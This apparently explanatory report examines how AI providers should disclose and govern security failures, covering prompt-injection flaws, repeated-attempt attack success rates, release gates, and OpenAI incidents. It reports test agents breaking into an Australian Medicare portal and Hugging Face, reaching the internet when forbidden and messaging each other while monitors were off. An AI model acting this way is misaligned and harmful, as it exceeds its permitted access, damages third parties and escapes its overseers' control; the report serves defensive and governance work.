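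But the record describes the problem in one sentence, as "AI command injection", which gives other providers very little information about how to avoid it. Customers also had to rely on Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. To check for themselves, they would have needed the dates when they were exposed and a log of what Copilot had read and sent. A record for a hosted AI service should include those dates and explain where to find the log, because all the customer can still do is look for past damage.

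Providers also struggle to prove that such a flaw is gone. A parameterised query passes the same test every time, but an attack on a model may fail ten times and work on the eleventh. If a provider repeats the attack n times after its fix and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures, a rate of 1% remains possible, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. This estimate applies only if attackers keep sending the same text.

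A provider has a much stronger case that a fix works if it removed a capability than if it trained the model to resist the attack. If an assistant can no longer send data to outside addresses, an attack can't extract data by that route, however it is worded, and a customer can test the restriction directly. A provider announcing a fix should therefore explain which approach it took.

### What do providers publish?

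Providers publish much less than the agencies asked for, at least about AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour.

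These counts measure only what developers published, and some developers presumably ran tests that they kept to themselves. The index also covers safety in general, not only security. Neither caveat should reassure a buyer much. A hospital can't use results that it never sees, and the sample consists of well-known products, so the developers of obscure ones may well disclose even less.

The largest developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's or system's tests, limits and risks. A security result in a system card means little unless the card also states how many attempts the attacker had. For example, Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model long since replaced by newer ones, reports tests using a set of strong prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan, an outside security company. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 4.7% of attacks succeeded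 when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with 100.

The first number alone would have given readers a very different impression, and they could not have calculated the others from it. If every attempt were independent, a rate of 4.7% would produce a success within ten attempts 38% of the time, which is close to the real result, but within 100 attempts 99% of the time, which is well above it. Presumably some kinds of attack failed however often the attacker repeated them. Providers therefore need to publish results for several numbers of attempts.

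The card also includes results for rival companies' models on the same attacks. This helps, although Anthropic chose the test, because results from different companies' cards are otherwise hard to compare. The attacks, the agent's tools and the safeguards can all differ. A buyer would want to know whether the attackers adapted to the defence, whether outsiders ran the test or only supplied the material, and how many ordinary tasks the protected agent still completed.

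### The Australian Medicare portal

Providers publish test results when it suits them, but the victim of a break-in needs information immediately. In a 2026 incident in Australia, the provider treated informing the victim like publishing test results, as something it could do when it suited the company.

During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are Australian,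 and it was still 18 June in the US when the agent got in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
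| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister makes it public | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The public date comes from Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), and the last two from OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

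The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials, and the agency agreed in a briefing for its minister. But the agent could run commands on a government server through a public web page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

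OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the break-in for 54 days. The company found it only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew that anyone could get into an Australian government server but failed to disclose this to the people who ran the server, who did not know.

Kwon said OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This caution is understandable, because people soon ignore a company that sends out alarming and mistaken notices, but Services Australia needed the facts OpenAI already had far more than the missing ones. A two-line email on 12 August would have been enough for the agency to start checking the portal. Once the real email arrived, the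 agency took less than six days to find it, confirm the flaw and shut the portal down. Kwon accepted at the hearing that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

OpenAI also chose the wrong channel. It wrote to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said staff had seen this as a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That inbox is the right channel for an outside researcher who notices a hole in a government website, but a company whose agent has gone through the hole and taken data, as OpenAI's had, should telephone someone on duty.

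The agency also made mistakes. Its staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and initially rated the incident as low impact. But Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. The provider therefore has a much stronger duty to notify the victim than in ordinary software, where the victim often has some chance of noticing first. Services Australia was also a third party, with no contract setting out what OpenAI owed it.

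OpenAI says that it now watches training runs in real time and notifies people before it fully understands an incident. As evidence, Kwon cited a later intrusion in New South Wales, which the company reported to the state government within 48 hours. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and that its search through about 50 petabytes of records was costing over $500,000 a day. These are the company's own accounts, though the New South Wales government could contradict the one about the 48-hour alert. An alarm on the day would have made much of the search unnecessary, so its cost is also a reason for better monitoring.

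### The incident practices of October 2026

Ten days after the hearing, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary list of ten practices for incidents like this one. The rest of the title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

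The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it harms no one outside the company. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. Including near-misses is sensible, because a company can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

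National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices. Several address what went wrong in the Medicare case:

- Developers should monitor agents in real time, and place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. OpenAI found the break-in by searching old records.
- They should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. OpenAI's records were at least good enough to identify a June break-in two months later.
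- They should check whether similar agents were involved in the same kind of failure, as OpenAI eventually did on a very large scale.
- They should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if that party was not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victim's responders. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, but 29 days late.

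The practices also partly address the problem of proving a fix. Before restarting an agent, the developer should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. A replay can show only that one route is closed, but it is better evidence than a promise, and the developer could describe the result to the victim.

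National Law Review's summary mentions no deadline in days for telling victims. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the final practice, on informing the public, calls for sharing details where appropriate and "as early as feasible". A company that waits to gather more facts can argue that it has met that standard. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did not forget victims, since notifying them is one of the ten practices, but a practice that doesn't specify how soon would not clearly have shortened those 29 days.

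The definition leaves out most of the attacks that worry customers. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, so the agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. An agent that leaks a hospital's files by itself causes a control incident, but one that leaks them because of a hostile email doesn't. Engineers need this distinction to decide whether to fix the agent's behaviour or its exposure to untrusted input, but the hospital needs the same notice either way. The provider should notify the hospital before classifying the event, because classification may take weeks. Other rules on cyber security incidents may cover the hostile email, but a company that builds its reporting process around the new definition could overlook it.

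Some of the legal advice that followed may also lead companies to disclose less. National Law Review suggests having a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports, where appropriate, so that they stay legally protected from disclosure. Any company would consider this, and it could still warn the victim promptly. But a company that has written its findings to keep them out of court will be reluctant to share them with the victim's engineers or other developers.

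A provider can report an incident to the government without informing the victim. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Neither would necessarily have reached the people who ran the Medicare portal. In Australia, news took nine days to get from the agency to the Prime Minister's office, and there is no reason to expect a warning from the government to reach an agency any faster.

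### Does disclosure help attackers?

The usual objection to disclosure is that it gives attackers a roadmap. CISA and its partners reply that "attackers are doing just fine without such roadmaps" and call the evidence for this overwhelming, but they don't present any of it alongside the claim. Their reply is fairly convincing for threat models and statistics on password practices, which help attackers little, but much less so for detailed accounts of flaws that customers haven't fixed yet. According to the Verizon study, the median organisation took 43 days to fix its critical flaws completely, so an attacker who reads about a flaw on the day it is announced could have weeks to exploit it.

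Coordinated disclosure is the standard compromise. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they then publish the flaw. Secrecy protects customers while the maker works on the fix. A deadline stops the maker from using secrecy to avoid fixing the flaw, which is why the agencies' model policy lets researchers publish after a set time.

The compromise works especially well for hosted AI services. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer without any of them having to act, so attackers couldn't use the June announcement against customers who are slow to update. The compromise works badly for open-weight models, because some people will keep using the flawed copy indefinitely. The developer should still disclose the flaw, since those users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, but it should publish a way to contain it at the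 same time.

Prompt injection has no general fix that a provider could wait for before disclosing, so the provider should separate information that helps buyers from information that helps attackers. Attackers already know that models can be fooled, and a success rate of 34% after ten attempts gives them little they couldn't learn by trying. A hospital that sees the same figure may decide to keep an agent away from its payroll. The exact text of an attack that still works would help attackers, so the provider can share it privately with outside testers and other developers.

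In the Medicare case, the victim also wanted to keep the incident quiet. On 18 September, Services Australia's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so an announcement could no longer lead attackers to an open server. It was still checking its logs and repairing its code, which justified a short delay, and the public heard six days later. A mutual consent rule lets either side block publication indefinitely, and here both sides had something embarrassing to hide. They could have agreed on a publication date at the start and postponed it only if the repair needed longer.

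## What has to change inside a provider's organisation?

OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare break-in 29 days before the company emailed the victim. Sending an email takes no new technology, but someone must be responsible for it and have the authority to send it before the facts are complete. Much of secure by design depends on this kind of authority. An engineer can build a sandbox, but can't alone decide to delay a launch for it, give up revenue from paid audit logs or drop a feature that a large customer wants.

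### Why senior executives have to lead

The third principle of the 2023 guidance is to "lead from the top". CISA and its partners argue that incentives for customer safety begin with the business goals that leaders set, before anyone designs a product. The guidance calls for security to be a "critical prerequisite to features and speed to market". Technical staff can advise on this, but they usually don't have the authority to drop a feature or delay a launch for the sake of security.

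Suppose a product team can launch an AI feature now or spend four more weeks on a sandbox. Waiting would cost $2 million in sales. Launching now would probably lead to 200 break-ins, which would cost customers $3 million and the company $300,000 in support and refunds. A product manager with a sales target would want to launch. So would a finance director who counted all the company's own costs. Waiting is clearly better once customers' losses are included. Choosing the delay takes a senior executive, because only someone at that level can both make the company count those losses and lower the sales target so that the product manager isn't penalised for waiting.

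Some people asked the agencies whether this principle is necessary if a company already follows the other two and publishes good evidence. The agencies answered that a company's mission and culture affect its products. They quoted the quality expert J. M. Juran, who wrote that upper managers had personally guided the work in companies that became leaders in quality, and added, "I am not aware of any exceptions." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Juran was describing companies that succeeded, and we don't learn how many others had committed leaders and still made poor products. A better answer is that the other two principles require decisions that no single department can make. For example, removing an old, unsafe protocol creates work for engineering and support, and the sales team may lose a customer.

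The agencies want each company to publicly name a senior executive who runs the programme and can influence product investments. They contrast this with "executive buy-in", which implies that somebody had to sell the idea to the leadership. A listed company would describe the programme in its annual report, as carmakers do with passenger safety. Business managers would give the board most of its regular reports on how secure customers are, because a chief information security officer usually reports on the company's own networks. A central council with members in each division would track progress, and councils of customers would discuss problems they have had using the product safely.

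A company could produce all of this without changing any of its products. Outsiders would learn more from a list of the launches it delayed, the features it dropped and the exceptions it granted in the past year. A company gives something up when it delays a launch or drops a feature, and a long list of exceptions would be embarrassing. If a large provider has delayed no launches and dropped no features in a year, its executives probably aren't making the trade-offs that the principle requires.

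### Who decides, on what evidence and at whose cost

The agencies don't prescribe an organisation chart. The table gives one division of decisions that would suit an AI provider.

| Function | What it decides | Evidence it needs | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and named executive | How much risk to customers is acceptable, and whether to override a stopped launch | Customer outcomes, overdue fixes, past exceptions | The whole company, through later launches and lost sales |
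| Product management | What a feature can do and how it is set by default | Threat model, field tests, data on unused permissions | The product's budget |
| Model training and data | Which data and model versions to use | Records of where data came from, tests before and after retraining | The training budget, with a reserve for retraining |
| Security engineering | Which limits to enforce outside the model | Results of attacks, classes of flaw that keep returning | A central budget for tools that all teams share |
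| Independent testing | Whether a product has met the conditions for release | Its own attacks on the product | A central budget that the product team can't cut |
| Support and incident response | When to switch off a function and warn customers | Customers' reports, logs, monitoring | The budget of the product that caused the incident |
| Sales and contracts | What to promise, within approved limits | Test results, list of residual risks | Sales, through the deals it turns down |
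| Pay and promotion | What counts as good work | Results for customers a year or more after launch | The bonus pool |

The cost of a security incident should fall on the team that could have prevented it. If a central department pays for every incident, launching early seems to cost the product team nothing. Shared security tools should be free to the teams that use them, because a team with a deadline will choose whatever is quickest. CISA and its partners call such tools "paved roads" and expect them to make development faster as well as safer.

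The agencies want security to count in hiring, promotion, salaries, bonuses and stock options, in sales and legal departments as well as engineering. They also warn against perverse incentives. For example, a bonus for having few known flaws discourages people from looking for them. It would be better to reward engineers for removing whole classes of flaw, and to judge product managers on how secure customers were in the year after launch. Salespeople could receive part of their commission only after any security exceptions in the contract have ended. Nobody should lose pay for reporting a near-miss.

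### A proposal for a browser agent

Suppose a product manager proposes a browser agent that reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms. In the first version of the proposal, the agent works in the user's own browser, which is already logged in to their email, bank and work accounts. The demonstration is impressive, but a hostile instruction in a product review on a web page could make the agent read the user's email.

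The threat model therefore has to include anyone who can put text on a page the agent might visit. The security engineers can't promise that the model will ignore such text, so the product manager changes the design to limit the agent's access, giving it a separate browser profile with no saved logins. Users sign in only to the sites a task needs, and the agent asks them before it buys anything.

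This makes the product less convenient, and the manager expects a fifth fewer users to finish setting it up. The named executive accepts the loss and lowers the product's first-year target to match. If the executive praised the safer design but left the target alone, the manager would soon have a strong reason to bring the saved logins back.

The proposal also has to explain how the company will eventually withdraw the agent, since this is easiest to plan before anyone depends on it. The agencies warn that features without a retirement plan can leave customers exposed, and they point to products that still use unsafe network protocols from the 1990s.

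### What NIST adds for AI

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) gives companies a common list of practices for this work. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST released version 1.1 in February 2022, and its project page still listed that as the final version in April 2026. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft that NIST had planned to finish by the end of March. It adds practices for continuous improvement and for reliable updates, preferably ones that customers can control.

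The AI supplement to the SSDF, SP 800-218A, has been final since July 2024. In this supplement, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) explain that AI blurs the usual boundary between a system's code and its data. They add one practice and six tasks to the SSDF, along with advice on many of the existing tasks.

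The new practice covers training data. Before using data, a provider should check it for signs of poisoning and tampering, record where it came from and note which parts have no known source. The provider should also include examples of attacks in the training and test data. If the browser agent's team trains on public web pages and recorded browsing sessions, it can't verify every page, but it can list the ones it couldn't verify. Booth and colleagues also suggest storing the data securely if feasible. This means paying for years for storage the team may never need, but examining the data later can help find the cause of a flaw.

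The advice for prompts is to log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs. A browser agent's inputs include every page it reads, so these logs need a retention limit. Providers should also protect configuration data from unauthorised changes. An agent's standing instructions are only about a page of text, so a developer can rewrite them in minutes. The provider should give the model, instructions, tools and permissions together a single version number. Without one, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what the agent was running when something went wrong.

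Booth and colleagues tell providers to retest a model when they retrain it or add new data sources. Providers should also retest an agent when they give it a new tool or rewrite its instructions, because these changes can open a route for attackers even if the model stays the same. The supplement also recommends setting criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version, which is hard if the provider has deleted that version. It suggests being ready to stop using the model at any time and continue by other means.

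The supplement is voluntary and isn't a checklist. It excludes deployment and operation, so a provider could follow it closely and still have no plan for the first month after customers start using the agent. It rates role-based security training as a high priority but commitment from upper management as only medium. This ranking is odd compared with the 2023 guidance, since managers decide whether staff have time to apply their training.

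### What it costs to protect the model itself

Providers also have to protect their own systems, especially model weights (the parameters that training produces). RAND, a US research organisation, reported in a widely used framework (2024) that training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without the provider's restrictions or monitoring. They could also practise attacks on the copy before trying them on customers.

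RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers that each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
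| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND doesn't estimate how much each level would cost, but the levels clearly require more than security spending. A company has to give up much more productivity and convenience to reach SL4 than to reach the lower levels. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. SL5 was not possible in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models that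 companies could build with proven technology, but its limited connectivity and fixed software make it a poor fit for most commercial products. Know-how is even harder to protect than weights, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

None of this stops a hostile web page from misleading the browser agent. RAND leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are unlikely to help anyone steal weights. A provider could therefore reach SL4 and still sell an agent that leaks its users' email. The board needs separate reports on the security of the company's assets and of its customers, especially if both depend on the same few engineers. Otherwise the company will probably put its own assets first, since it bears the whole loss if someone steals them.

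### Who may stop a launch?

A release gate stops a product from proceeding until it has met stated security conditions. The browser agent might have gates before development, before a trial with a few thousand users and before general release. The company should write the conditions before it sees any test results, because people under pressure to launch will find reasons to accept any results.

For the trial, the conditions could be that:

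- no test attack makes the agent use an account for anything outside the user's task;
- the agent completes at least 70% of ordinary tasks with its protections on;
- the incident team can switch the agent off for every user within 15 minutes;
- the logs are good enough to reconstruct what the agent did.

The 70% condition rules out an agent that passes by doing nothing, and tells the executive whether the protected product is worth selling.

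An AI product can pass a security gate by luck. Suppose attacks on an agent have a true success rate of 2%, and the gate requires 100 test attacks in a row to fail. If the attempts are independent, the agent has a 13% chance of passing (0.98^100). If the product team can make trivial changes and try again, its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is about 51% (1 − 0.867^5). The testers should therefore combine the results of all rounds unless the team has made a real change to the design.

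The head of independent testing should be able to stop a launch without anyone else's approval. Booth and colleagues keep the SSDF's rule that a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design should review it, and rate this a high priority. Testers also need protection from people who are unhappy with their decisions. At SL4, RAND expects the security team to be able to refuse compromises that others in the company want. RAND applies this to protecting weights, but the reasoning applies equally to customers' data.

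Testers can be too cautious because a delay doesn't hurt them, so someone must be able to overrule them. That should be the named executive and never the head of the product. The executive should record which condition the product failed, why the launch can't wait, who is exposed and what protects them in the meantime. The override should expire on a fixed date, after which the function switches off unless the team has fixed the problem. The board should see every override at its next meeting, so it can tell if every launch gets one and the gate is stopping nothing.

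Suppose the testers attack the browser agent 200 times, and in six of those attempts a hostile product review gets the agent to copy a login code from the user's webmail. The product team wants to train the model to resist such text and launch immediately, because a rival has just released a similar agent. The executive instead delays the trial by three weeks while engineers use ordinary software to block webmail sites. Users lose a function many of them wanted, but the testers can check the block directly.

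### After the launch

Once the agent is on sale, a large customer asks for a version that works with its employees' existing logins. Salespeople can offer any setting on an approved list, but this one isn't on it, so security engineers have to assess the request and the named executive has to approve it. If the provider agrees, the contract should describe the residual risk in terms the customer's staff can understand, and the exception should have an end date.

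Sales also can't charge extra for the agent's audit logs or for connecting it to the customer's login system. Some software makers have argued that few customers ask for such features and that the features cost money to maintain. CISA and its partners reply that few customers will call to complain, some don't understand the benefits, and every feature costs money to maintain. They want the cost of security included in the price every customer pays.

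A few months later, a user reports that the agent submitted a form the user never saw. A support worker whose pay depends on closing cases quickly might suggest a new password and close the case. The company should require support staff to pass any unexplained action to the incident team within an hour. The team member on duty can switch off form-filling for everyone without asking the product manager, and must warn affected customers within a day even if the investigation isn't finished. Staff will use this power only if they trust the company not to punish an honest false alarm.

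The engineers find that a hidden instruction on one page caused the problem. They could block that page, but they instead look for every way the agent can submit a form and make them all pass through a single check. This takes two weeks, so the product team has to postpone a feature it had promised.

Later the training team produces a model that completes more tasks, but the testers find that it is also more likely to follow instructions hidden in images. The agent stays on the old model until the engineers have dealt with this. The training team has to keep both models running, which is expensive, and it will press for a quick switch unless its budget allows for the overlap.

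After three years the company replaces the agent. Turning off the servers would leave the agent's software on customers' computers, possibly with active logins, so the company cancels those logins and removes the software. It deletes the recorded sessions it no longer needs, gives customers time to move their work elsewhere, and keeps someone available to answer reports of old flaws. This work brings in no new revenue, so the original plan had to include money for it.

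### Safety and security teams

An AI developer may have a safety team, which studies harmful behaviour by the model, and a security team, which defends against attackers. If the safety team tests a browser agent without attackers, and the security team tests only the servers, neither team tests how the agent behaves under attack. Both can then report good results even though the product is dangerous.

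The two teams also want different levels of access to a model's weights. Safety researchers often need close access to study how the model works, while Booth and colleagues suggest that providers consider preventing all human access. Both requests are reasonable, and neither team should decide alone. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can ease much of this conflict. Researchers could run approved experiments on the weights without being able to copy them, but they would have to wait whenever they needed a new kind of experiment.

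The teams should at least share a release gate and a single incident queue, with one person responsible for each case until the customer is safe. It's less clear that they should merge, since an expert in training methods may know little about criminals, and the more urgent work could crowd out the rest.

### A provider without specialists

A company with ten employees can't staff eight functions. CISA and its partners hope that better tools will narrow the gap between small makers and large ones. Booth and colleagues let organisations adapt or omit items according to risk and cost, and suggest they consider using an existing model instead of building one. A small firm that rents its model has no weights to protect, but it depends on the developer for information about the model. RAND advises organisations at the lowest security level to rely on existing security products, because building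 their own is likely to introduce new flaws.

At a small firm, the founder can be the named executive, and two people can take turns on incident duty. Someone who didn't write the feature should review its design. Before launch, the firm can pay an outside tester and agree in advance which results would stop the release. It doesn't need a security council or a section in an annual report.

But a small provider's customers lose just as much in a break-in, so the provider should limit its product to what it can supervise. If nobody is on duty at night to switch off a browser agent, the agent shouldn't use customers' accounts then. For some products, this limit will mean not offering an agent at all, and the provider may lose business to larger or more reckless rivals.

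### Can a company follow every process and still fail its customers?

A company can hold every meeting, complete every review and still ship a product that attackers break into easily. This is the most serious objection to reform by committee, gate and report. NIST calls the SSDF's practices "outcome-based", but many of the outcomes are things the company itself does, such as reviewing a design. CISA and its partners ask companies to measure objectively how their security efforts work in the field, report the results regularly and use them to change how they develop products. Three measures would cover much of this if the company defines them carefully.

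Time to fix should run from the first credible report until nearly all affected customers are safe. Many companies would prefer to measure only until they publish a patch, which leaves out the time customers remain exposed because they haven't installed it. The average can also hide the worst cases. If a company fixes eight flaws in five days each and two others are still open after 200 days, the median for its completed fixes is five days. Companies should therefore also publish the age of their oldest serious open flaws.

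The share of customers who keep the safe defaults shows whether people find the provider's settings workable. The provider should measure this share by sessions as well as by customers. If 95% of customers keep the browser agent in its separate profile, but the other 5% are large companies that account for 40% of all sessions, only about 60% of sessions have the protection. A falling share may mean that the default is too strict for ordinary work. If so, the provider should redesign it before blaming its customers.

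Counting repeat flaws of the same class shows whether the company fixes causes. After the engineers send every form through a single check, the number of flaws that let a web page make the agent submit a form should fall almost to zero. If testers find five more the next year, some part of the agent is still bypassing the check. The company should publish the number of flaws along with how much testing it did. For prompt injection, it makes sense to group flaws by what the attacker achieved, since the wording of the attacks will keep changing.

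A company would also like to count the customers whom attackers harmed, but a small count is hard to interpret. Suppose the browser agent's trial has 200,000 sessions and no known break-ins. If sessions are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 200,000, at a 95% confidence level. At ten million sessions a month after general release, that would be up to 150 break-ins a month. This assumes the company would have noticed every break-in during the trial, but OpenAI took 54 days to notice one at a government agency.

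Results arrive too late to help companies decide whether a new product is safe to launch, so they still need reviews and gates. But the results can show which reviews and gates work. If the browser agent passes its gate and customers then report forms they never approved, the gate was testing for the wrong thing, and the company should change the gate's conditions before the next launch. If a review has found nothing for two years while outsiders kept finding flaws in the same products, the company should replace it with something better, even if an auditor approved of it.

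## What happened when companies reorganised around security?

Microsoft has reorganised around security twice, so it offers the longest record of what an order from senior management can achieve. The first attempt followed Code Red and Nimda, two worms that spread through Microsoft's software in 2001. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then the chairman, emailed all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to fix security problems rather than add features whenever they had to choose between the two.

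Microsoft then had 8,500 Windows engineers stop development for ten weeks to train in security and search their code for flaws, according to Gates's account a year later. In 2004 the company made the exercise permanent as the Security Development Lifecycle, which requires threat models, automated code checks and a final security review before release.

The early results were mixed. Microsoft counted far fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, the first server version to go through the process, than for Windows 2000 over a similar period after release. But Windows Server 2003 still contained the flaw exploited by Blaster, a worm that spread across Windows computers in August 2003. A year later, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned the firewall on by default, which protected people who wouldn't have known to turn it on themselves.

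### Microsoft's second attempt

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated serious incidents for the US government, published its findings in April 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and that the company had drifted away from Gates's memo. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, and only because it had paid extra for detailed logs. The Board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider pausing new cloud features until security had substantially improved.

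Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. It tied part of senior executives' pay to security, made security part of every employee's performance review, and appointed deputy chief information security officers for its main divisions. In its April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said the work so far was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 19 times the effort it made in 2002, when the company was a fifth to a quarter of the size.

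Of the 28 objectives in the same progress report, five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft had removed 6.3 million unused cloud tenants (customers' separate areas of its service) and moved the keys that sign logins into better-protected hardware. Both changes close off routes that attackers had used, so they are better evidence of improved security than a count of training sessions. But they are changes to Microsoft's systems, and don't show what happened to customers.

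Three months later, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft product that many customers run on their own servers. Microsoft had issued patches on 8 July 2025, but the attackers found a way around them, and the company had to release emergency updates about two weeks later. The original patches had blocked particular routes of attack without fixing the underlying weakness, the habit that secure by design is meant to break. One incident in old server software doesn't prove that the initiative failed, especially since most of its work concerned the cloud, but outsiders have little else to judge by. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and no public body has repeated the investigation.

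### The warnings OpenAI missed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber attack tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's records show that its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

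On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The response leaders didn't realise that the agents had been communicating or understand why it mattered, although others in the company had seen it. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week.

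Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. That alarm started OpenAI's investigation, and the company connected its alarm to the intrusion on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

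Two choices about the evaluation made this more likely. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but it didn't run those monitors on this test, in which agents worked with reduced safeguards. It also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved and that might have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Someone with authority over the test could have required monitoring and removed or capped the unsolved tasks without knowing what flaws the agents would find.

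OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is weak evidence that the monitoring would detect the next incident, because the company improved it using what it learned from this one.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the runs resume one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and moved staff to security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

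On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed this work because of test results, since Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed the critical rating, and it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by several weeks.

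Some of the new controls have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. The company also now requires staff to justify continuing after the most serious alarms. In June, staff looked at an alarm and found no sufficient reason to stop. Under the new rule, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that such an alarm is false, and must otherwise pause the activity.

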